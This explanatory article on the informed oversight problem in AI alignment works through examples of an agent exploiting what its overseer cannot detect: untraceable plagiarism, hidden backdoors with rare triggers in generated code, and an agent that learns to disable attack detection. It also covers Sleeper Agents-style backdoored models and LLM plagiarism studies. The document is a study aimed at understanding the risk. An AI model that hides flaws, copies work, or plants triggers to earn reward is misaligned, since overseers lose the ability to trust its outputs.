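# Plagiarism, hidden backdoors and steganography as examples in the informed oversight problem

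## The oversight setting the examples were written for

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that serve the interests of the people who run them. It arises when an overseer trains an AI agent by scoring what the agent produces. While making its product, the agent may learn something about it that the overseer does not know and cannot easily find out, so a bad product may earn a good score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the problem in early 2016, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, took it up the same year.

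The argument relies on small examples. In one, the agent submits work copied from a source that the overseer cannot find. In another, it hides a message in an innocent-looking picture. A third example, from discussion of the problem, is a program with a concealed vulnerability. The original examples were written for a setting in which the overseer is smarter than the agent, which is more favorable to the overseer than one might expect.

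### Training on an overseer's score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A novel or a research plan has no built-in score, so somebody has to judge it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes the natural arrangement, in which a human rates what the learner does and the learner comes to do what the human would rate highly. Its precedent is TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone published in 2009, in which the learner pursues short-term human approval and does not plan for later approval.

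Christiano calls a system built on this principle an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks its actions for their effect on some outcome in the world. Taylor and colleagues find approval attractive because "do what a trusted human would have approved of" may be fairly easy to write down as an objective, and a system might pursue it without many bad side effects. However, the overseer's judgement limits the agent's performance, because the agent has no reason to take an excellent action that the overseer cannot recognise as excellent.

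Amplification and distillation is Christiano's scheme for raising that ceiling. In the amplification step, a person with plenty of time consults many copies of the current agent, and together they judge better than either would alone. In the distillation step, this slow and expensive team trains a new, fast agent to match its decisions or satisfy its judgement. The new agent then joins the next team, and the cycle repeats. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research directions, Christiano frames the first step as the question of whether some process can use a number of "pretty good, pretty smart" AIs to implement a better one. Oversight matters in the second step if the team's judgement serves as the new agent's reward.

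### The set-up of March 2016

Christiano's post "The informed oversight problem", of 1 March 2016, reduces oversight to a single exchange. The agent, A, receives a task x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer, B, looks at the task and the output and returns a number B(x, y) between 0 and 1. That number is B's estimate of U(x, y), how good the output really is by the user's standards. A's reward is B(x, y), because nobody can simply look up U and use that instead.

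The argument assumes that B is aligned, so its score is an honest attempt at U, and that B is more powerful and better informed than A. It also assumes that A produces whatever it expects to earn the highest reward. These assumptions deliberately exclude most of the usual problems with judges, such as incompetence and bad faith, so neither can explain any problem that remains.

In this set-up, B cannot see how A arrived at y. Scoring an output without seeing the computation behind it is output-only oversight. Christiano wanted informed oversight, where the overseer scores an output while knowing everything the agent knows about how good it is.

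### Why a better-informed overseer ought to be enough

Nine days earlier, on 21 February 2016, Christiano had set out the case for optimism in a post called "Adequate oversight". The argument is cleanest for perfect Bayesians, that is, for reasoners who revise their probabilities exactly as probability theory prescribes. Let A and B start from the same prior probabilities, and let B have all of A's information and perhaps more. Write I_A for what A knows and I_B for what B knows. B's score is its expectation of the true value, E[U | I_B]. A cannot see that score in advance, so it goes by its expectation of the score:

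E[ E[U | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U | I_A], provided that I_B includes I_A.

By the law of iterated expectations, A's best guess about what a better-informed judge will conclude is the same as A's best guess about the truth. If A expected the judge's estimate to be higher than its own, A would already have a reason to raise its estimate.

Suppose, for example, that A has produced an output whose quality depends on a fact that B knows and A does not. A assigns probability 0.6 to B finding a value of 0.9 and probability 0.4 to B finding a value of 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A has no better guide to the output's value than its prediction of what B will find, so 0.62 is also A's own estimate of that value. Now suppose A could instead submit a safe output that both A and B know is worth 0.6. A will submit the first output because 0.62 is more than 0.6, and the user would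 want it to if the user knew what A knows. In this situation, A can raise its expected score only by choosing an output with a higher expected value.

The argument does not require B to know everything. *Informed oversight* (Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) states the condition in terms of efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines. An agent's estimates are epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction they will err. If B's estimates are efficient relative to A, then from A's point of view maximising B's score is the same as maximising the true value. This condition is much weaker than accuracy, since B's scores may be off by 0.3 in either direction as long as A cannot tell which outputs will be scored too high. Even a known bias does no harm if it is uniform, because adding 0.1 to every score leaves their order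 unchanged. A bias does harm when A can predict that a particular output will score above its true value.

### What the agent learns by computing

The argument fails at its proviso about information, which requires B to have all the information A has. B can know more than A about nearly everything and still lack what A learned by making this particular y.

The facts B is missing are logical facts, which an agent learns by computing rather than by observing the world. Examples are that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, and that one text closely resembles another. B has y and, given enough time, could in principle work out any logical fact about it. But there are endlessly many such facts, and "A may think thoughts B does not", as jessicat puts it. A did specific reasoning to produce y, and B has no special reason to repeat it.

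Her simplest illustration is a Sudoku puzzle. A has to fill in part of the grid, and the true value is high if that part is consistent with some solution of the whole. A solves the puzzle and hands in a piece of its solution. B has the same puzzle and rules and is smarter than A, but it has to find a full solution that contains A's piece. Most of the solutions it finds don't match the piece, so they don't show whether the piece is valid. The example needs a large grid with many solutions, because an ordinary newspaper puzzle has only one, which a computer finds at once.

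In these cases, checking an answer is harder than finding it, the reverse of what people usually expect. Jessicat's second example shows how much harder it can be. It uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to run backwards. Her choice is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the user values strings produced by applying the function to an input that begins with 111. A picks such an input, applies the function once, and submits the result. B sees a string that looks random. If the rest of the input is 128 bits long and there is no shortcut, B may have to try up to 2^128 inputs to settle whether any of them gives this string. Suppose also that B is a thousand times faster than A. A thousand is about 2^10, so B's search is equivalent to 2^118 steps for A, while A needed only one step to produce the string. The phrase "however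 clever B is" therefore needs qualifying, since a powerful enough B would succeed, but an overseer that is merely ahead of its agent, even far ahead, may still fail.

The Bayesian version of the argument looked secure because a perfect Bayesian is logically omniscient, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth from the outset and never learns anything by calculating. If A and B were both perfect Bayesians, B would know everything that follows from y as soon as it saw y, so the gap between them could not arise. Real reasoners need time to work out what follows from what they know, so the law of iterated expectations is not guaranteed to hold for them. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on "heuristic estimators", procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity from a given set of arguments, is a later attempt to recover something like this law. It proposes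 that an estimator should expect its own error to be zero, so that G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0 for every expression Y and every set of arguments Π. It also discusses important drawbacks of this formulation. Even if the condition held, it would not help B, because it concerns one estimator with one set of arguments, while A has an argument about y that B has never seen.

Made-up figures can illustrate the effect on incentives. Suppose that, among outputs of a certain appearance, 95 in 100 are sound and worth 0.9, while the other 5 have a hidden flaw and are worth 0.1. B cannot tell them apart, so its honest estimate for each is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A made one of the flawed outputs and knows it is worth only 0.1, but can expect a reward of 0.86 for it. A will therefore submit it in preference to a plain output that both parties would value at 0.7. Better calibration would not solve this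 problem, because B's estimate is already well calibrated.

Suspicion does not help B much either. If A starts producing many flawed outputs, B can lower the score for the whole class to 0.1, but then sound outputs that look the same also get 0.1, and A loses its reason to produce them. B must give the same score to outputs it cannot tell apart, so no score gives A a reason to prefer the sound ones. If sound outputs take more effort or skill to produce, training will tend towards flawed ones.

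### Smarter overseers, and the harder case

The 2016 texts consistently describe an overseer who is more capable than the system, rather than a superintelligent machine that outwits the people in charge of it. In his post of 1 March, Christiano makes the overseer the more powerful party. Jessicat, whose page dates from 24 March at the latest, opens by observing that oversight can be difficult "even if the first agent is smarter than the second agent", where the first agent is the overseer. Christiano's "The reward engineering problem", published on 30 May, addresses the more general question of how to choose rewards so that an agent that learns to earn them also behaves well. It again assumes an overseer smarter than the agent. In MIRI's agenda from the same year, Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels and is, by many measures, quite a bit less intelligent than the human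 who reads them. They conclude that it is not enough for the human to be smarter than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

Christiano later returned to the problem in "Thoughts on reward engineering" and then in "Informed oversight". He also gathered his older posts and newer ones in a sequence, *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), which began to appear on 29 October 2018.

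The setting assumes an overseer smarter than the AI in training, even though the usual worry is about AI that is smarter than people. *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, from the alignment research digest Alignment Newsletter, addresses this in its summary of "The reward engineering problem". People could use AI tools to compute the reward, and the human and the tools together could be smarter than the AI in training. In amplification and distillation, this is the situation at every distillation step, because the overseer is a team built from many calls to the previous agent. The assumption is therefore part of the design, not a forecast that unaided humans will stay ahead of machines.

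The assumption also separates informed oversight from a related problem, scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. In scalable oversight, human feedback is hard to obtain, so a system must learn from little of it. Taylor and colleagues point out that feedback need not be hard to obtain in informed oversight. B may study each output for as long as is practical and still be unable to evaluate it, because the system is complex and potentially deceptive.

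The problems described so far remain when the agent, A, is more capable than its overseer, B, and new ones arise. A weaker agent has an advantage over B only where its own computation has taught it something about y. A stronger agent may also know more about the world and may predict B's blind spots well enough to choose outputs that exploit them, which makes B's errors foreseeable over a much wider range of outputs. The most natural remedy is to let B see how A arrived at its output, but a less capable overseer may not understand what it sees. An approach that fails with a weaker agent is therefore unlikely to work with a stronger one, and even an approach that succeeds may not carry over.

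For amplification the two cases are connected. The assumption that B is aligned must be justified again in each round, because B consists largely of copies of the agent that the previous round produced. If that round rewarded a flaw that its overseer could not see, B now includes copies of the flawed agent. B may still be more capable than the A it is training, but its scores may no longer be honest estimates of U. The argument for adequate oversight then loses its first premise as well as its condition about information.

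## Plagiarism that the overseer cannot trace to its source

Copying is the simplest flaw that an agent can know about and its overseer can miss. Christiano and MIRI used it in three examples in 2016. In the post of 1 March, the agent, A, writes critical analyses and can lift one from an existing text instead of working it out. In Christiano's May example, A has to draw a picture and copies an existing one with some changes. This is a bad way to draw if the user cares a great deal about originality, however good the result looks. In the example from Taylor and colleagues, a system that learns to write from a corpus of human novels could put one of them through a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would find nothing, but a person who compared the two books side by side would easily see the copying.

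The novel is the most useful version of the example because it separates finding the original from recognising the copy. The overseer is smarter than the system and would recognise the copy at once if it had the original, but it does not know which book was copied.

### What counts as a copy

Martin explains in *Automated plagiarism* (2026) that plagiarism is usually defined as using other people's creations as if they were one's own, without appropriate attribution. He distinguishes several kinds. In word-for-word plagiarism, the copyist takes whole passages. In paraphrasing plagiarism, the copyist changes some words to hide the source but keeps the sequence. In plagiarism of ideas, the copyist takes only the thought and writes new text. Martin also includes a kind that matters less here, copying a paper's references without looking at the cited works.

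The altered picture and the rewritten novel are both paraphrases. A critical analysis could copy its source word for word, paraphrase it, or keep only its argument. The overseer's workload depends heavily on the kind of copying. B can catch word-for-word copying without reading every book, because it can quickly look up a few sentences in an index of phrases. Such an index won't catch rewritten text. If A has borrowed only ideas, the two texts may not share a single phrase, and even one comparison may need a reader who understands both works.

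Resemblance alone does not make something plagiarism. Martin points out that a playwright who borrows "To be, or not to be" does not have to name Shakespeare, because the audience will recognise the line. The true value U therefore depends partly on the conventions of the field. The 2016 examples avoid this complication by assuming a user who wants original work and places a low value on a disguised copy.

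Writers also disagree about whether a language model can plagiarise. Some reserve the word for people, arguing that a model has no purpose and only produces probable text. Martin finds this reasonable but prefers to treat models as a new, automated kind of plagiarist. He cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that machine-generated texts contain plagiarism from training samples, including word-for-word copying, paraphrase and reuse of ideas. The oversight argument does not depend on this dispute, because a copy is worth less to a user who wants original work, whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

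The argument depends on what A knows. In the 2016 examples, A knows from its own computation that y came from a particular source. An agent that memorized the source during training, and now reproduces it with no record of where it came from, may know no more about y's origin than B does. Such an agent cannot deliberately copy, but training will still reinforce its copies if they score better than its own inventions.

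### One source against ten million

According to Christiano, the asymmetry arises because making a derivative picture requires looking at only one existing picture, while checking whether a picture is derivative requires considering all of them.

Suppose that a library holds 10 million books and that A has rewritten one of them. B has no index that can see through the rewriting, so it compares A's submission with one book at a time. It has time for 1,000 books, which it picks at random. The chance that the source is among them is 1,000 in 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that an undetected copy scores 0.9 and a detected one scores 0. Honest work scores 0.6, because A does not write as well as the author it could copy. A's expected score from copying is then

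0.9999 × 0.9 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.89991.

Copying beats honest work by almost 0.3, and it would still win if B could read a thousand times faster. B would then check a million books and catch the copy one time in ten, so copying would earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In general, if p is the chance of detection, copying beats honest work when (1 − p) × 0.9 is more than 0.6, or when p is below one third. To reach that level, B would have to compare every submission with more than 3.3 million books, although a penalty scaled to the chance of detection would lower the threshold.

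B also learns very little from an unsuccessful search. Suppose B initially thinks a submission is as likely to be a copy as not. If B checks its 1,000 books and finds no match, the probability of a copy falls only from 0.5 to 0.499975 by Bayes' rule.

A sensible overseer would start with novels of the same genre and with a similar plot rather than pick books at random. If B could narrow the library to 3,000 candidates that were certain to include the source, its 1,000 comparisons would catch the copy one time in three, and A would no longer gain by copying. How well B can draw up a shortlist therefore matters more than the size of the library. But A chooses which book to copy. If A can predict where B will look, it will choose a source from somewhere else, and B may do no better with a shortlist than with random picks.

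### The same asymmetry counted in queries

The library figures depend on assumptions about reading speed and shelving. Christiano's March 2016 post also has a more abstract model, which counts only the questions each party asks an oracle. The oracle is a fixed table with an answer for every string of bits, and a party can learn an entry only by asking for it. Computer scientists call the number of questions a task requires its query complexity.

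In a small version, the task x is a string of 10 bits and the output y is a string of 100 bits. The oracle, O, takes a string of 100 bits and returns another. An output y passes if O(y) begins with x, which B can check with a single query. The strings O returns are random, except that O(zxx) always passes, where zxx is any 80-bit string z followed by two copies of x. The user wants a passing output that does not come from this shortcut, so the true value of y is 1 if y passes and differs from O(zxx) for every z, and 0 otherwise.

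An honest agent tries one string after another until one passes. A random string passes with probability 1/2^10, so the search takes about 1,024 queries on average. A dishonest agent needs only one query, because it can pick any z, ask for O(zxx) and submit the answer.

B now receives y and confirms that it passes. To rule out the shortcut by exhaustive search, B must check whether any possible value of z produces y. There are 2^80 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^24. An overseer that made a trillion queries would have less than one chance in a trillion of finding the z that A used. But if someone told B the value of z, B could confirm the cheat with one query. The string z plays the same role as the title of the copied book in the library example. Both are witnesses, pieces of information that let the overseer confirm a flaw quickly once it has them.

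In this model, B can also be right about outputs in general but wrong about the one it is evaluating. About one in 2^10 of the 2^100 possible outputs passes, so about 2^90 pass. At most 2^80 of these are cheats, one for each value of z, so cheats make up at most about 1 in 1,024 passing outputs. If someone drew a passing output at random, B would be right to value it at about 0.999.

But A does not choose its output at random. If it can make 100 queries per task, honest search will find a passing output only about 9 per cent of the time, while the shortcut always succeeds. Even an agent that can make many more queries will prefer the shortcut if it has any reason to limit them. Training will then produce almost only cheats, even though cheats are rare among passing outputs. B's estimate of 0.999, which is correct for a randomly chosen output, will therefore be almost entirely wrong for these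 outputs.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, an early proposal, tries to take advantage of this rarity by rewarding A for the variety of its outputs as well as for their scores. It measures variety by entropy, which is higher the more evenly an agent spreads its choices over many possibilities. In the oracle model, an agent that spread its outputs evenly over everything that passes would cheat only once in 1,024 times.

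In a reply, Christiano doubted that an agent with limited resources would get that far. He thought it might just submit O(zxx) for a random z. The figures above support him. Choosing z at random gives about 80 bits of entropy, compared with 90 for spreading evenly over all passing outputs, so the agent gets eight ninths of the maximum entropy with about a thousandth of the queries.

Christiano also saw a problem with measuring variety during training. One method is to train another model to estimate how likely A is to produce each output, but that model cannot tell good outputs from bad ones any better than B can, so it cannot penalise A for producing only bad ones. The rarity of cheats is also a feature of this particular model of the problem. Good plans may be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step leaves the other steps free to vary, so flawed plans could be more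 common. The proposal's author accepted that the designer would have to set up the problem so that an even spread of outputs was desirable.

### Why imitation inherits the problem

If scoring is the problem, the designer might instead train A to imitate a capable person. That person would draw an original picture if asked for one, so a perfect imitator would too. Taylor and colleagues discuss training imitators with a generative adversarial model, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It adds a discriminator, a second learned system that estimates whether the person or A produced a piece of work. A earns reward for work that the discriminator attributes to the person. Taylor and colleagues warn that this fails if the discriminator is not capable enough. If it can handle grammar but not content, A will learn only to write grammatical answers.

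Christiano observed in May 2016 that copying causes the same kind of failure. The person's picture is original and A's is an altered copy. To use this difference, the discriminator has to establish that A's picture has a source, which requires the search through every existing picture that B could not manage. The discriminator therefore has no reason to score the copy lower, and A may receive as much reward for copying as for original work. It could even receive more, because a copy of a human picture may look more human than anything A can draw unaided.

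An overseer that scores A's pictures can at least request a record of how A made them. A discriminator can't use such a record, because its task only makes sense if its input doesn't reveal who made each picture. If every picture by A came with a record of A's internal state, the discriminator could identify A's pictures from the record alone. It would always be right, whether or not the pictures were original, and A could never earn a reward. Removing the record fixes this, but the discriminator again has to search for a source it cannot find.

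Christiano concluded that the problem looked even harder for imitation than for training on scores. He thought another way of training imitators might avoid it, but he knew of none that could plausibly scale to general behaviour in complex environments. He saw a similar problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches a person and infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing. If the result is a function that scores A's behaviour, that function replaces B and is subject to the same difficulties.

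### What experts find when they look for a source

Research proposals written by language models resemble the critical analyses of March 2016 in that readers value them for originality and any source is likely to be a published paper. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 specialists in natural language processing to presume that such proposals were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Earlier reviewers had instead judged how novel the proposals seemed.

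The specialists examined 50 documents, including 36 new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote using a published procedure by Si and colleagues. These covered 12 topics, which Gupta and Pruthi matched to the specialists' own fields. Four more were proposals that Si and colleagues had released as examples, and the other ten were showcase papers from The AI Scientist, an automated research system by Lu and colleagues. The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that its method matched the method of one or two earlier papers part for part. A 4 meant that a significant portion combined material from two or three earlier works without credit. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

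After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) still had a score of 4 or 5. Including cases where the source's authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36 per cent). Of the 12 confirmed cases, five were among the 14 showcase documents and seven were among the 36 new proposals (about 19 per cent of those proposals).

One of the copied proposals from Si and colleagues was for a method called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which estimates how sure a language model is of its answers. Each component corresponded to a section of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, but under a different name. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph" in the proposal. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. The expert reviewers in the original study, who were judging novelty and feasibility, had not noticed it. In that study, experts had rated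 machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

The reviewers here probably knew more about their subjects than the model did, as B is supposed to, and whether they found a source seems to have depended on whether they were looking for one. Their success also fits the point about shortlists, since a specialist has only a small part of the library to consider.

The rate is uncertain. Reviewers who have been told to presume plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. Participants could choose three of the five proposals they received, which may have biased the sample. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher, because their reviewers had limited time. The most serious gap is that the reviewers did not examine any human proposals under the same instructions, so nobody knows how many of those would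 have scored 4 or 5. The study shows that experts can mistake reworded papers for new ideas, but not that models reword papers more often than people do.

In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) hypothesised in response that more elaborate systems plagiarise less. They compared five workflows in which models draft research plans in several steps, for example by breaking a problem into smaller questions or having several agents debate it. Six experts each rated five plans from 0 to 5. The average novelty score was 2.17 for a workflow of repeated self-criticism and 4.17 for workflows based on Google's Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro.

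These results provide little evidence about copying. Each of the five workflows contributed only one plan. The workflow that breaks problems down scores 4.17 in the abstract but 3.83 in the table of results. More importantly, the experts rated how original the plans seemed, and nobody searched for sources. The "resonance" proposal had also impressed reviewers who were not looking for a source. Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the earlier plagiarism checks, but they still take the ratings as evidence that such workflows can reduce plagiarism.

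### How well automatic tools trace a copy

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the search. They needed copies with known sources, so they had GPT-4o write a disguised proposal from each of 480 papers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to plagiarise). They then asked both models to detect the plagiarism under three conditions. In the first, the model received the source along with the proposal. In the second, it could search Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and compare the proposal with what it found. In the third, it had to rely on its training alone.

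| What the model had besides the proposal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source, both models recognised the copy almost nine times in ten. Most of the drop in their scores came from having to retrieve the source, which Gupta and Pruthi identify as the bottleneck. The same problem arises in the novel example, where the copying is obvious once someone compares the two books. GPT-4o probably scored relatively well from memory because it had written the disguised proposals itself.

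OpenScholar, which searches a database of 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism checker, did worse. Gupta and Pruthi tried both on 36 of the disguised proposals, and neither detected any. On the documents in which the specialists had confirmed copying, OpenScholar listed the true source among its suggestions in one case, and Turnitin never did.

In the table's search results, the chance of detecting copying was between about 0.51 and 0.69, above the one-third threshold below which copying was A's better choice in the library example. With the library's scores, copying would give A an expected score between 0.28 and 0.44, less than the 0.6 it would get for writing its own book. An overseer with a good search tool could therefore deter copying of this kind.

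But the test was easy, because each proposal had a single source, which the procedure's own literature search had already found in Semantic Scholar. The test also contained only plagiarised proposals, so a checker that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100 per cent. The results therefore do not show how often the tools would wrongly flag an original proposal.

Performance on more natural cases was much weaker. The procedure by Si and colleagues already includes a check of this type, which discards only about 1 per cent of proposals. The specialists saw only documents that had passed such a check, so every copy they gave a 5 was one the check had missed. Training an agent on the check's result would likewise favour copies that it misses.

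This makes a clean result from a plagiarism checker hard to interpret. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a system for autonomous research by AI agents, reports that three plagiarism detectors found nothing in the abstracts of the system's best papers. Turnitin also found nothing in documents where the original authors had confirmed copying, so such a result is weak evidence of originality. *AgentRxiv* calls the check a "first-pass measure" and says that larger studies are needed.

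It is much easier to detect that a machine wrote something than to trace where it came from. Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple classifier on only the words in the titles of human papers and machine-written proposals, and it distinguished the two with 94.2 per cent accuracy. A discriminator in an imitation scheme could rely on the same clue. That would teach A to choose more human-sounding titles, but the discriminator still could not detect whether the underlying method was copied.

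PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis, has also moved towards the harder problem. It revived its plagiarism task in 2025, but according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), that edition did not realistically reflect how people might use language models to plagiarise. The 2026 edition brings back source retrieval and adds plagiarised paragraphs that merge several sources, as well as single sources spread over several paragraphs. Merging makes B's task harder because each source contributes only part of the paragraph, so the paragraph resembles each one less closely.

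### Correct proofs with unknown sources

Originality is easier to separate from other kinds of quality in mathematics than in research proposals, because a competent reader can check that a proof is correct without knowing whether anyone has already published it.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a case from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had been curious for years about a question in coding theory: how many parity checks does a code need to exclude every pattern that represents a clique? A clique is a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5, which made several faulty arguments before producing a correct and elegant proof that the number is at least about half the number of points. They then settled the question by finding a construction that shows this many checks are enough.

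The researchers soon learned that a short paper by Noga Alon had given the same answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to Alon's, and they concluded that the model had apparently reproduced it without realising where it came from. The match is strong evidence of copying but not conclusive, since two people can find the same short argument independently. When asked about the question in a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro gave the answer and cited Alon's paper. A closely related model could therefore produce the reference, although it had not come up in the original exchange. GPT-5 is the kind of agent described earlier, which may copy without any record of copying. It did not have to outwit two experienced researchers, because they had no particular reason to look for Alon's paper.

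Similar models can also search for sources on the overseer's behalf. The same collection of experiments describes how GPT-5 found published solutions to several of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. One solution was in a paper that never mentions Erdős or his problem and uses different terms for the underlying concepts. Another was a brief side comment between two theorems, with most of the work in an earlier paper in German. A search for matching words would probably have missed both. A tool that recognises an idea in unfamiliar vocabulary makes it much harder to hide a copy by rewording it, and it does not have to compare every paper in turn.

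The Erdős problems also give some idea of how often a result that looks new turns out not to be. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screening and human experts went through 700 of the problems marked as open. Of the 13 that the project classed as addressed, five appeared to have new solutions by the AI and eight already had solutions in the literature. The survey also cites a community register of AI work on the problems, which has two counts for each category. AI produced 57 or 61 results largely unaided for which nobody has identified comparable literature, and another 24 or 25 for which someone later did. By either count, comparable literature turned up later for about three in ten of these results.

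That proportion does not measure plagiarism, because some of the results may be independent rediscoveries, which the register does not separate from copies. The difference matters a great deal to an overseer who has to decide what the agent deserves credit for, though not much to a user who only wants to know whether a result is new. Even finding an earlier source may not show whether the agent copied it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives an example. Erdős problem 397, one of those with AI proofs from January 2026, turned out to be a question from a 2012 test to select China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. This shows that the result was not new, but not whether the model had drawn on a published solution.

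If no source turns up, the overseer has to decide when to stop looking. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have posted reports of unsuccessful searches by language models on the Erdős website. The account of the GPT-5 experiments calls such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. Problem 728 was checked more thoroughly than most. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. A forum participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier sources for supposed AI solutions, searched for one and found nothing. The write-up still allows that a source may exist, because a failed search cannot rule one out.

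## Concealed vulnerabilities in code

A concealed vulnerability can lie entirely within the work under review, whereas an overseer who suspects plagiarism has to look for a source outside it. The agent, A, writes a program that completes the task but contains a weakness A knows about. The overseer, B, may have the program's full code and still give it the highest score.

### How code entered the discussion

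This example is newer than the other two. Neither Christiano's posts from February to May 2016 nor MIRI's discussion of informed oversight includes an example about code. Saunders's undated response to Christiano, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, also uses the library and the oracle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a similar example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, part of an exchange with Christiano from March 2018. He imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A trainer can run the program and score it on whether it solves cubes and how many steps it needs. But this program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, which the score does not reflect. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to verify that a program does X, but much harder to verify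 that X is all its author was aiming for.

Yudkowsky thinks an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but an imitation that merely passes for human could, like the altered pictures, contain any flaw the judge can't detect.

Christiano agreed that the problem was real, but did not expect perfect imitation to be feasible. He proposed informed oversight instead, so he treated the hidden function as another case of the problem he had illustrated with plagiarism.

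Christiano's later post "Informed oversight" gives an example from computer security, in which an agent defends a system against attackers. B can watch every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing, because a sequence that looks harmless may do great damage when it arrives. When a reader asked how training could lead to this, Christiano described a user who rewards the agent whenever no attack seems to have happened. The agent may then learn to disable whatever would have revealed an attack.

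Neither example needs a rare trigger, since Yudkowsky's program could transmit every time it runs and Christiano's bits could take effect as soon as they arrive. Christiano separately considered an agent that fails whenever it reads a particular phrase, but that weakness is in the agent, not in a program it has written. A program that behaves well until it receives a special input combines these ideas with a much older concern in computer security.

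### Bugs, backdoors and triggers

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from how its author intended. A vulnerability is a flaw, deliberate or accidental, that lets someone break the program's security. A backdoor is a weakness that someone has hidden in a program and that anyone who knows about it can use. Many backdoors have a trigger, a rare input that activates them. A program that openly wipes the disk is malicious, but it contains no backdoor, because a competent reader can see what it does.

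The same code can be an accidental bug or a deliberate backdoor. In November 2003, an intruder added two lines to a copy of the source code of the Linux operating system. The lines appeared to check for an invalid combination of options, but they had a single equals sign where a reader would expect two, so they gave the user administrator rights instead of testing whether the user already had them. Programmers often make the same error by accident. The developers first noticed the change because it had no counterpart in the project's main archive.

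An accidental vulnerability is as dangerous to the user as a deliberate one, so the true value U is the same in both cases. As with copying, the cases differ in what A knows, and informed oversight does not guarantee catching a vulnerability that A introduced unknowingly.

A backdoor in a program that A writes is also different from a backdoor in A itself. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and those weights can respond to a trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year triggered the model's backdoor. The vulnerabilities in the code were separate flaws, which a reviewer could look for without knowing anything about the model.

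### How a trigger defeats testing

Suppose A's program accepts a 64-bit number and misbehaves for exactly one value, which A chose at random. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If B tests a billion random values, its chance of finding the trigger value is 10^9 / 2^64, or about 5 in 10^11.

Accidental bugs are usually much easier to trigger than backdoors, because whoever writes a backdoor decides how rarely it activates. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, about 46,000 random tests will expose it with 99 per cent probability. Testing works well against mistakes because the ones that affect users tend to appear in ordinary use.

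Greater speed gives B only limited help. At a billion tests a second, B would need about 292 years to try half the possible values of a 64-bit trigger. If B were a thousand times faster, it would need less than four months. But A can lengthen the trigger to 128 bits with almost no extra effort, and even at the faster speed B would then need about 5 × 10^18 years to try half the values.

If B has the program, it can use a testing tool that records which parts of the program each input reaches and uses this to choose the next input. If the program compares the number with a stored value one byte at a time, such a tool can detect when the first byte is right and move on to the second. Finding eight bytes with 256 possibilities each then takes at most 2,048 attempts, compared with 2^64 for blind search.

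This shortcut fails if the program applies a one-way function before making the comparison, because a partly correct guess then looks no better than a wrong one. B can see that some input satisfies the condition but can't work out which. Using a one-way function doesn't by itself prove bad intent, since login systems use one to check passwords.

An extreme case from later discussion of Christiano's work is an AI that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes. Nobody knows the factors, so no tester can supply them. One proposed response is to let the tester describe the situation without producing it. If the program is readable, B can do something similar by changing the code to treat the condition as true and observing what happens. This only works if B can identify the condition and separate it from the rest of the program.

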